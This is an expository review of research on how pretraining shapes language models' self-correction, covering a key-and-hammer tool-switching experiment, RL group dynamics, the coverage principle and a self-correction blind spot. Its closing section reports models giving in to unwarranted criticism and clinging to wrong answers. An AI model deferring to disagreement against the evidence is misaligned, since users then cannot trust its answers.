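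*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* covers 40 checkpoints and six sets of problems, including code, logic and trivia. In 231 of the 240 combinations, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted mistake, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. For the models' own mistakes, more pretraining again predicted pointing out errors better than it predicted fixing them. The correlation between the logarithm of pretraining compute and the rate of explicit reflection ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across the six sets. The correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.09 on trivia to 0.69 on a task about finding the right input for a program.

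Some of these recoveries involve little reflection. The researchers counted any correct answer after a faulty solution as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the fault, so a model that ignored the earlier reasoning and remembered the answer to a trivia question would count. However, their classifier for explicit reflection missed 24% to 39% of the cases that human annotators identified, so the rates of explicit reflection are probably too low.

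They also tested how much the cue contributed, using planted mistakes in grade-school math. They compared "Wait," with no cue at all and with the much stronger "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *S* + (1 − *e*) × *N*

Here *e* is the share of answers in which the model explicitly points out an error, *S* is its accuracy with the stronger cue, and *N* is its accuracy with no cue. For example, if *e* were 40%, *S* 70% and *N* 20%, the result would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. When a model takes "Wait," as a sign of error, it does about as well as if the text had stated that there was one, but otherwise the word makes little difference to its accuracy.

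As pretraining continued, *e* rose, so the models became more likely to check for a mistake after an ambiguous cue. They also got better at recovering from mistakes without a cue, though they mostly didn't mention the mistake.

Countdown provides no such cue, so a model has to start checking without one. The closest measurement is the 0.6% rate of unprompted reflection reported in *From Emergence to Control*. That rate is for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 problems, which would be three answers if the model answered each problem once. A version of the model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reflected in almost all its answers.

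The researchers then took the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point where it had written a word such as "wait", and gave this text to the base model to continue. The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, about 30 times the rate in its own answers. The inserted text may have helped by reaching a point where reflection was appropriate, or just by sounding like someone thinking aloud. In either case, the low rate in the base model's own answers depends both on how seldom it gets into a context that favors reflection and on how it behaves there.

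The 0.6% comes from a Qwen model, even though Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen checks and backtracks naturally. Their Qwen was twice as large, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Every failed attempt at Countdown ends in a number that differs from the target, so the failure is visible in the text, whereas a wrong step in a competition problem usually looks like any other step. The measures also differ. Gandhi and colleagues counted any explicit move to a new approach, while *From Emergence to Control* focused on markers of second thoughts, especially the word "wait".

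The findings are therefore compatible, since pretraining on ordinary text can give a model some ability to reflect when a cue or suitable context brings it out, but the model may still very rarely reflect unprompted. Reinforcement learning depends on the unprompted rate, and it strengthens unprompted reflection only if attempts that include it reach correct answers more often than other attempts do. On Countdown, Qwen apparently started with enough useful backtracking for this to happen, and Llama didn't until it was primed.

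Essential AI conjectures that a pretrained model is likely to develop into a good reasoner if its level of self-reflection is above a critical threshold. The contrast between Qwen and Llama fits that idea, but two models are too few to show whether there is a sharp threshold or a gradual effect. The researchers were surprised to find so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web text, and they leave open which parts of the text produced it. Researchers could answer that question for OLMo-2, because its training data is public, but not for Qwen or Llama.

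## Changing course after failure in a fully known corpus

The contrast between Qwen and Llama suggests that a behavior must be common enough in a base model for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. But comparing two models with undisclosed corpora can't show how common it must be. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, could vary the behavior's frequency directly because they wrote the whole pretraining corpus. They studied a simple way of changing course, switching tools after the first one fails. Their models had no supervised fine-tuning, and the reward favored switching at the right moment, so neither rival explanation applies.

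### The key-and-hammer game

The corpus consists of 9 million short text games. In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, might come with a key and a hammer. The key, the chest's default tool, normally opens it four times in five, and the hammer does nothing. For a small share of chests the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has just failed can't tell whether the key jammed or the rule changed.

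Let ν be the probability that the rule has changed. If it has, the key is certain to fail every time. If it hasn't, the key fails *k* times in a row with probability 0.2^*k*. By Bayes' theorem, a player who has seen *k* failures should believe that the rule has changed with probability

π(*k*) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^*k*)

For a rule that changes 5% of the time, one failure raises the belief that it has changed to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. A second failure raises it to 57% and a third to 87%.

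When the player has one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. With a 5% rule, the best policy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

The scripted player that generated the corpus follows a looser policy, switching tools with probability π(*k*) after *k* failures. After two failures, it switches to the hammer 57% of the time and otherwise tries the key again. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would switch at the same rates. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues pretrained small GPT-style models on the corpus, most with 10.7 million parameters. They tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and default tool, and included 30 others as filler.

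They then trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of outcome-reward reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the model leaves the room within a limit of four to seven moves, and 0 otherwise. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

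The base models matched their corpus closely. The table shows the probability they gave each of the two tools for a rule that changes 5% of the time.

| Failures of the key | Ideal belief that the rule changed | Share on the hammer, base model | Share on the hammer, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive. They switched less after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and more after two, even though most winning games use the key and could have taught them to persist with it. When the rule changes 30% of the time, one failure is enough reason to switch, and in that case the hammer's share rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible policy. The models' probabilities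 no longer matched the evidence, because the reward depends on winning and not on accurate beliefs.

### Making the switch rare

The corpus of those games contained many well-timed switches. To make them rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added a second scripted player, which keeps using the key until the key has failed four times. By then it is too late to win under the move limits used in reinforcement learning. The more games this late player played, the rarer the early switch became, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures down to 1 in 23,000. The late player also handled the filler obstacles, so the models couldn't learn the early switch from those instead.

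This lowers the conditional frequency of switching. The corpus still contains many games in which the key fails twice, but the player usually keeps trying it. The late player's games therefore resemble published text with unnoticed errors more than text from which a writer has deleted a failed attempt.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained ten base models at each of seven levels of rarity, then ran reinforcement learning on each with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4, as did 9 of 10 with groups of 16. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. In those runs, although the reward favored the switch, training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base models had given to the hammer. The models almost never tried the hammer at the right time,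 while the key kept succeeding and became even more likely.

Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the default fails.

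Individual runs were sharply divided, but the odds of learning the switch declined gradually as it became rarer. Across the three group sizes, 21 of 30 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, and 10 of 30 did when it appeared in roughly 1 of 115.

### Counting successful groups

A group in which every attempt fails has no effect on the model, because if all the rewards are 0, their average is 0 and so is every advantage. A group in which every attempt succeeds has no effect either. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

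*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a small example in which a model had to press colored buttons in the right order. When the order was green, blue, red, the model succeeded in 60% of attempts before GRPO, which raised the rate to 100% within eight updates. When the order was red, red, green, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero.

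In the key-and-hammer game, a group can strengthen the switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer in time and wins. Let *q* be the probability that a single attempt by the base model does this on a given problem. Then a group of *N* attempts includes at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Adding up these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups:

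*D* = Σ *r* · (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*)

The sum is over the different problems, each with its own *q*, and *r* is the number of times each problem comes up. Everything in the formula is available before reinforcement learning starts.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to 400 runs to relate *D* to the chance of learning the switch:

chance = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ *D*))

The chance is about 10% with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. The figure of 35 is measured rather than derived from theory. It probably reflects how many small pushes towards the hammer it takes to outweigh the steady pushes towards the key. Consistent with this, runs with lower learning rates, where each push is smaller, needed two to three times as many successful groups.

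The count also explains why larger groups did worse with the same total of 102,400 attempts per run. Suppose that 5% of problems have a changed rule and that an attempt at one of them has a 2% chance of a winning switch (the second figure is invented). A run would then produce about 102 winning switches on average, whatever the group size. Groups of 4 would cover 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed rule, and the winning switches would fall in about 99 groups. Groups of 256 would cover only 400 problems, about 20 of them with a changed rule, so the winning switches would fall in at most about 20 groups. According to the fitted curve, the chance of learning the switch would be 96% with groups of 4 and 25% with groups of 256. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues reason that extra winners in a group add little because the first one already points the group towards the hammer.

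| Frequency of the switch in the corpus | Reinforcement learning | Runs that learned the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23 | Groups of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | Groups of 64 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | Groups of 256, on 400 problems | 1 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | Groups of 256, on the same 400 problems eight times | 10 of 10 |
| 1 in 232 | Groups of 4, 16 or 64 | 0 of 30 |
| 1 in 232 | Four or eight times as many attempts | 15 of 20 |

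The earlier failure at 1 in 232 occurred because the runs were too short to include enough successful groups. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch (last row), close to the 15.1 that the curve predicts. These 20 runs were apparently among the 400 used to fit the curve, so the match is weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. For a switch ten times rarer still, the curve implies that half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original budget.

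The chance of a winning switch also grows during a run. After 100 steps, it was six times as high on problems that the model had practiced eight times. Restarting from the base model loses this progress. When the researchers used their whole budget on one run, the switch appeared for 9 of 10 models. When they split the same budget into 2, 4 or 8 runs, each started from the base model, it appeared in at least one run for 7, 5 and 3 of the 10 models.

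Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how such growth can reinforce itself. In its simplest model, the average push towards an action equals the action's probability multiplied by its advantage. An action that starts with a probability of 1 in 232 therefore gets about a tenth of the push of one with the same advantage that starts at 1 in 23. A few lucky early successes also make later ones more likely, which helps explain why two runs with the same settings can end differently.

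### The coverage principle

The idea that post-training depends on what the base model already does has a more general mathematical form. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a model's *coverage profile* as

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(*y* | *x*) / π̂(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N* ]

Here π̂ is the model and π is a distribution of responses it should cover, such as those of a skilled player. The probability is over prompts *x* and responses *y* drawn from π. The profile is the share of π's responses that are at least *N* times less likely under the model than under π, so a low value means good coverage.

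For example, after two failures the original scripted player uses the hammer 57% of the time. A model that learned from a corpus with the switch in 1 of 232 decisions uses it about 0.43% of the time, or about 132 times less often. If we treat this single decision as the whole response, Cov_N is 0.57 for *N* up to about 132 and zero beyond that.

*N* corresponds to a sampling budget. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model produces *N* responses and a checker picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that with about *N* samples, the gap in reward between this method and a target policy is of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-*N* sampling to work. They prove no such result for reinforcement learning and say its minimal requirements are unclear. Unlike best-of-*N* sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, reinforcement learning can make a rare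 response rarer before a success is sampled.

The paper's main theorem, on how pretraining produces coverage, bounds Cov_N by two terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. The first depends on how many models training could produce, counting even slightly different ones separately, and it also shrinks as the *N* in Cov_N increases. The second depends on a much coarser count of those models. Neither term grows directly with the response's length, unlike the usual measure of prediction error over a whole response. A model can therefore cover its corpus well even when that error is high.

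The bound is less reassuring for rare behavior because it is an average over the whole corpus. Suppose a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the training set has 5,000 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears, in which case the best-fitting model may give it a probability of zero. Yet the coverage profile rises by only 0.0001. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to show that the average can stay good when a rare response is missing, but a good average doesn't help anyone who needs that response. The theorem also guarantees only that the model will cover its corpus. If writers have deleted nearly every example of a behavior, a model can cover the remaining text perfectly and still seldom produce that behavior.

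### A film quotation and a competition problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the principle on larger models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make a well-known film line about a box of chocolates more likely and another copy to suppress it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both copies for producing the line. The table shows how often each copy produced it before and after reinforcement learning.

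| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

A model's starting probability of producing the line is a better predictor of the outcome than its size. The largest unmodified model never produced the line and never learned it, while Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and learned it almost perfectly. Qwen2-7B's success rate stayed flat for about 40 steps before it rose. Runs in the key-and-hammer game similarly need enough early successes.

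Clay and colleagues repeated the test with one problem from the 2025 AIME math competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reward for the correct final answer raised the unmodified model from 3.9% to only 10.2%. The copy that had first learned the solution went from 26.6% to 85.9%. They then tried a dense reward, in which another language model judged the solutions and gave partial credit for any of five correct intermediate results. With this reward, the unmodified model reached 92.2%.

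The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can teach behavior with negligible support in the base model if the reward is detailed enough. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the model started with a 3.9% success rate, which isn't negligible. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would include a correct answer nearly half the time. The suppressed copy started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, although it learned to reach more of the intermediate results. Partial credit helps when success is uncommon, but it requires knowing the intermediate steps in advance, which is easy for a single math problem and hard for something like noticing a mistake in an essay.

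### Does reinforcement learning create behavior or only strengthen it?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides, much of which relies on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models often catch up when both get many attempts. This suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion, showing that a base model can do almost as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning when only the first two tokens of each answer are chosen for it.

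Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the functions *f* and *g* separately, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them the composition *f*(*g*(*x*)), which their earlier training had not included.

Qu's own experiment suggests when such combinations can be learned. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then failed completely on the two Qwen models but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those few successes, which had not shown up on the test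 problems, were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work.

A little supervised training also made a large difference. After 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. Cai and colleagues found a similar effect on competition math. Plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then ran three rounds of training, each starting with a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, which raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The new methods came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create them on its own.

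Part of the dispute is about words. Under a common form of reinforcement learning that penalizes distance from the base model, the ideal result is

*q*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β)

where *p*₀ is the base model, *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this formula to show that training multiplies the probabilities that already exist. The multiplier can be enormous. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, enough to take it from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. On paper, then, rarity is no great obstacle. It becomes one in practice because the model has to sample the response before it can earn the reward.

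Language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in a strict sense training never creates a new behavior. Li and Liu therefore propose calling a behavior new if the base model couldn't practically produce it within a given budget. By that standard, the same training method can either create a new behavior or strengthen an existing one. In the key-and-hammer game, the switch at 1 in 232 was out of reach with the original budget but not with eight times as much. Similarly, in a mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reasoning about the reward.

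The key-and-hammer results also show more than strengthening. A model could learn to switch for a rule on which it had never tried the hammer, provided it had switched successfully on other rules. Similarly, a base model might not need examples of backtracking from every subject, as long as it sometimes backtracks successfully in a few and the habit carries over.

### From tiny models to large ones

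The largest model in the key-and-hammer experiments has 85 million parameters. Across 910 runs with 13 training setups, including three model sizes, the number of successful groups was always a better predictor than the number of successful attempts or problems. Size made no detectable difference to how many groups a run needed. But when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to predict the results for one model size from the others, the prediction failed. There is therefore little reason to expect the figure of 35 to hold for a model with billions of parameters.

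The templated text may matter more than the size. All 39 rules have the same structure, with an obstacle, a default tool and an alternative. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that a success on any rule strengthens one shared mechanism, which would explain why runs learned all the rules or none, but they haven't looked inside the models to check. Ordinary failures have less in common. A failed software test and a contradiction in a proof call for different next steps, so learning to change course after one may help less with the other. A large model might then need enough successes for each kind of failure. But ordinary text contains people changing course in many ways, which could give a large model a better start than the rarest corpora gave these small ones.

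Developers of large models act on the same principle. Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, rarely declined to answer questions when it didn't know the answer. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the behavior had to be present before reinforcement learning could reinforce it, so the developers first added it through SFT. They also discarded questions on which every attempt earned the same reward. This was an engineering decision, not a controlled test of how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it.

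Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a larger model. They translated the game into ordinary English for OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After a single failure, the final, post-trained version switched 95% of the time where its preference for the default tool was weak and 74% where it was strong. Across the nine rules, the correlation between the strength of the preference and the rate of switching was −0.97. As in the small models, earlier learning affected how readily the model changed course.

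Part of that correlation existed before any failure, when the model was already less likely to choose the alternative if it strongly preferred the default. The high rates also suggest that OLMo has no general reluctance to switch tools, at least when the prompt includes a list of alternatives and a warning that tools can fail. Post-training had increased its switching after one failure. But these were single decisions in games that the researchers had set up. When the final version played whole games with unchanged rules, it won only 60%, and nearly all its losses came from replies that weren't valid moves. The researchers couldn't run reinforcement learning on it or count its successful groups, so they haven't yet tested the count on a model pretrained on ordinary text.

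## Correcting a user's error but not one's own

A model that learned about corrections mostly from people correcting each other might not correct itself. Tsui (2025) gave 14 open chat models the same mistakes, presented either as the user's or as the model's own, and found that the models corrected the user's mistakes much more often (*Self-Correction Bench*). But these models had all been post-trained, so the difference could come from post-training rather than from the pretraining corpus.

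### The same mistake in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Anyone who controls that text can write the start of the reply and let the model continue it. Tsui used this to put an error either in the user's message or in the model's reply.

In the simplest example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is. When the model's reply already contained "The answer is 3", the model ended its turn without correcting it. When the user's message contained the same sentence, the model replied that this was wrong and that the answer was 2, so it could both do the sum and object to a wrong answer.

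Tsui measures the gap with a score called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A blind spot score of 0 means the model recovers equally often from both kinds of error, and a score of 1 means it recovers only from the user's. On 286 trivial questions like the one above, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 79.7% of the user's errors and 13.6% of those in its own reply, which gives a score of 1 − 13.6/79.7, or 0.829.

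Tsui also used 1,313 grade-school math problems with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from real model solutions. Across the three sets and 14 models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy, including in tests where Tsui added a word after the error in the model's reply.

| Error appears in | Trivial questions | Grade-school math | Harder math |
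|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots.

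The two conditions differ in the position of the turn as well as in who made the error. A model has to respond to a user's message, but a reply that ends with "The answer is 3" is already complete, so part of the gap may come from a tendency to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the turn's position.

Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations differ depending on whether an error is in its own reply or in the user's message. Tsui subtracted the average difference while the model processed an error in its own reply. On the grade-school problems, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy after a user's error was 65.2%, so the difference in activations explains only part of the gap.

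### Mistakes the models made themselves

The main test used only planted errors, and models find it harder to fix most of the mistakes they make themselves. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given and not corrected, then showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the set of problems.

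The main limit on the 64.5% figure is that changing the apparent speaker made no difference for roughly nine in ten natural errors, possibly because the model didn't know the right answer. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors a model could have caught. The planted errors show that the blind spot exists, but they greatly overstate how many everyday mistakes it explains.

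Stronger models may have even more trouble correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model. It proposes that stronger models avoid shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix.

### Correction words in fine-tuning data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. As evidence, Tsui counted seven words and phrases that often introduce a correction, including "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on". In each of five widely used sets of ordinary post-training data, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets of reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

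These counts are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so length must account for some of the difference. "But" and "However" have many uses besides correcting a mistake. The counts measure overall frequency, so we can't infer from them what a model would learn to do after an error.

In a more direct test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model improved on math problems even though more than 98% of the traces were not about math, so it had apparently learned a general habit. The training used LoRA, which had failed in the synthetic math experiment, but Llama could already correct users' errors.

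| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | User's errors, before → after | Errors in own reply, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% |
| Grade-school math | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% |
| Harder math | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% |

Since the blind spot is a ratio, it also shrinks when a model gets worse at correcting users. The model did get worse at this on two of the three sets, but its improvement on errors in its own reply was much larger than the decline.

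Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3 then reached an average accuracy of 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a word that made models revise everything they wrote would also raise accuracy. The benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer.

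"Wait" barely changed the activations that distinguish the two speakers, so it seems to work in another way. Tsui suggests that the models learned during pretraining to associate such words with reconsidering. If so, they learned what to do after "Wait" but rarely write it in their own replies, and their failure to correct themselves would reflect a weak disposition rather than a missing capability.

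Tsui links the shortage of corrections to the human writing used in post-training. People who write example answers polish them, and raters prefer answers without visible mistakes. Synthetic data and feedback from AI models inherit this preference. Tsui didn't count correction words in pretraining text or run the test on base models, so the evidence mainly supports the rival explanation that fine-tuning data lacks corrections. Even that explanation needs more support, because adding examples of corrections can fix a weakness that had some other cause. Running the same test on a model before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning would show whether it creates the gap.

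### Recovery partway through a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a math solution, used another model to insert an error, and let the original model continue. In one case, the altered text gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with that rate, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem.

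Silver and colleagues call this behavior "robust", but the planted errors sharply reduced accuracy. On grade-school problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and that of the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Only DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed high, falling from 96.4% to 89.3%. The researchers note that their planted errors may be unusually easy to notice.

The two studies mostly agree on the facts. Silver and colleagues show that ordinary models sometimes correct themselves without a cue, and Tsui's models did too, though less often than they corrected users. Silver and colleagues didn't test errors made by users, so they couldn't measure this gap. They conclude that training for reasoning amplifies a behavior that ordinary models already have, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs an existing behavior to strengthen.

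A theoretical account from 2026 instead blames the way errors spread through the network. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, multiply together matrices that describe how a small change in the model's internal state at one step affects the next. The product's *spectral radius*, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue and indicates whether a disturbance eventually grows or dies out. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its effect exceeds

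(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The account has serious problems. The theory predicts a blind spot when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should trigger a correction. To explain why "Wait" works, the paper uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which its theory predicts no blind spot. The proof also derives that the word's effect must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

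The theory also doesn't match Tsui's experiment. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance that arises during generation and the user's error as fixed text, but in the main test Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text. The paper's supporting experiments have a baseline blind spot of 64.5%, identical to Tsui's average over 14 models, even though the paper describes tests on only four models, two of which have low blind spots. The paper therefore gives little reason to prefer error propagation to training data as the explanation.

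### Taking back a wrong answer

Tsui's natural errors left open whether the models knew the right answers. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, dealt with this by keeping only wrong answers that a model could recognize as wrong. For example, they asked for a politician born in New York City, and the model answered "Hillary Clinton". If the same model, asked separately where Clinton was born, gave a different city, they kept the example. They then let the model continue from its original answer to see whether it would retract it, meaning acknowledge unprompted that the answer was wrong. (Retraction is narrower than failure disclosure, which is about whole tasks.)

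Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted only 1.5% to 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When they did retract an answer, it was wrong at least 77% of the time.

One reason the models often failed to retract their wrong answers is that they stopped writing. On the questions about people's birthplaces and professions, Llama-3.1-8B ended its reply or sentence right after the answer 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers instead of 25.8%. This supports the suspicion that part of the gap Tsui found comes from replies that already look complete. But on questions that named a parent and asked for their celebrity child, the retraction rate stayed near 14% even with the added word.

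Yang and Jia also tested whether retraction depends on what they call the model's belief, meaning whether its activations just after an answer resemble those that follow true answers or false ones. They measured this with a probe trained on unrelated questions. The probe was not very good at identifying correct answers, but it was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. When they shifted the activations towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Shifting them towards "true" almost eliminated retractions.

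The models therefore usually treated a wrong answer as true just after writing it, rather than detecting the error and keeping quiet, even though they could give the contradicting fact when asked separately. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches models to trust the preceding text, but Yang and Jia didn't trace the models' belief in their wrong answers to any stage of training.

Fine-tuning raised the retraction rate sharply. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow each right answer with "is the correct answer" and each wrong one with "is not the correct answer". The model then rejected 84.5% of wrong answers on the first type of question and 90.3% on the second. The probe's readings also matched the facts more closely, so training changed more than the wording of the replies.

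The fine-tuned model also rejected more correct answers. If about half of the test answers were correct, as the reported rates suggest, it rejected about 24% of the correct ones on the first type of question, up from 3%. It had also learned to give a verdict after every answer, so it didn't have to decide when to check. The training may therefore not carry over to ordinary replies, where a model has to start checking on its own.

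### Clinging to an answer and giving in to criticism

A model that rarely retracts an answer may still abandon it when someone disagrees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both tendencies in the same models. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice attributed to another model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in some conversations, but in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

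Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer added no information about the city, but it made Gemma more confident. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The apparent author also mattered in Tsui's test, but here Gemma had an explicit opportunity to revise.

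Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose that a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched in this situation unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect.

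Models might cling to their own answers because writers rarely reverse themselves in text. Rarity is a less natural explanation for why models yield to criticism, since people online often ignore or resist it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer to others, in which case the reward used in that training would be the cause. They didn't test models without that training, so this remains a conjecture.

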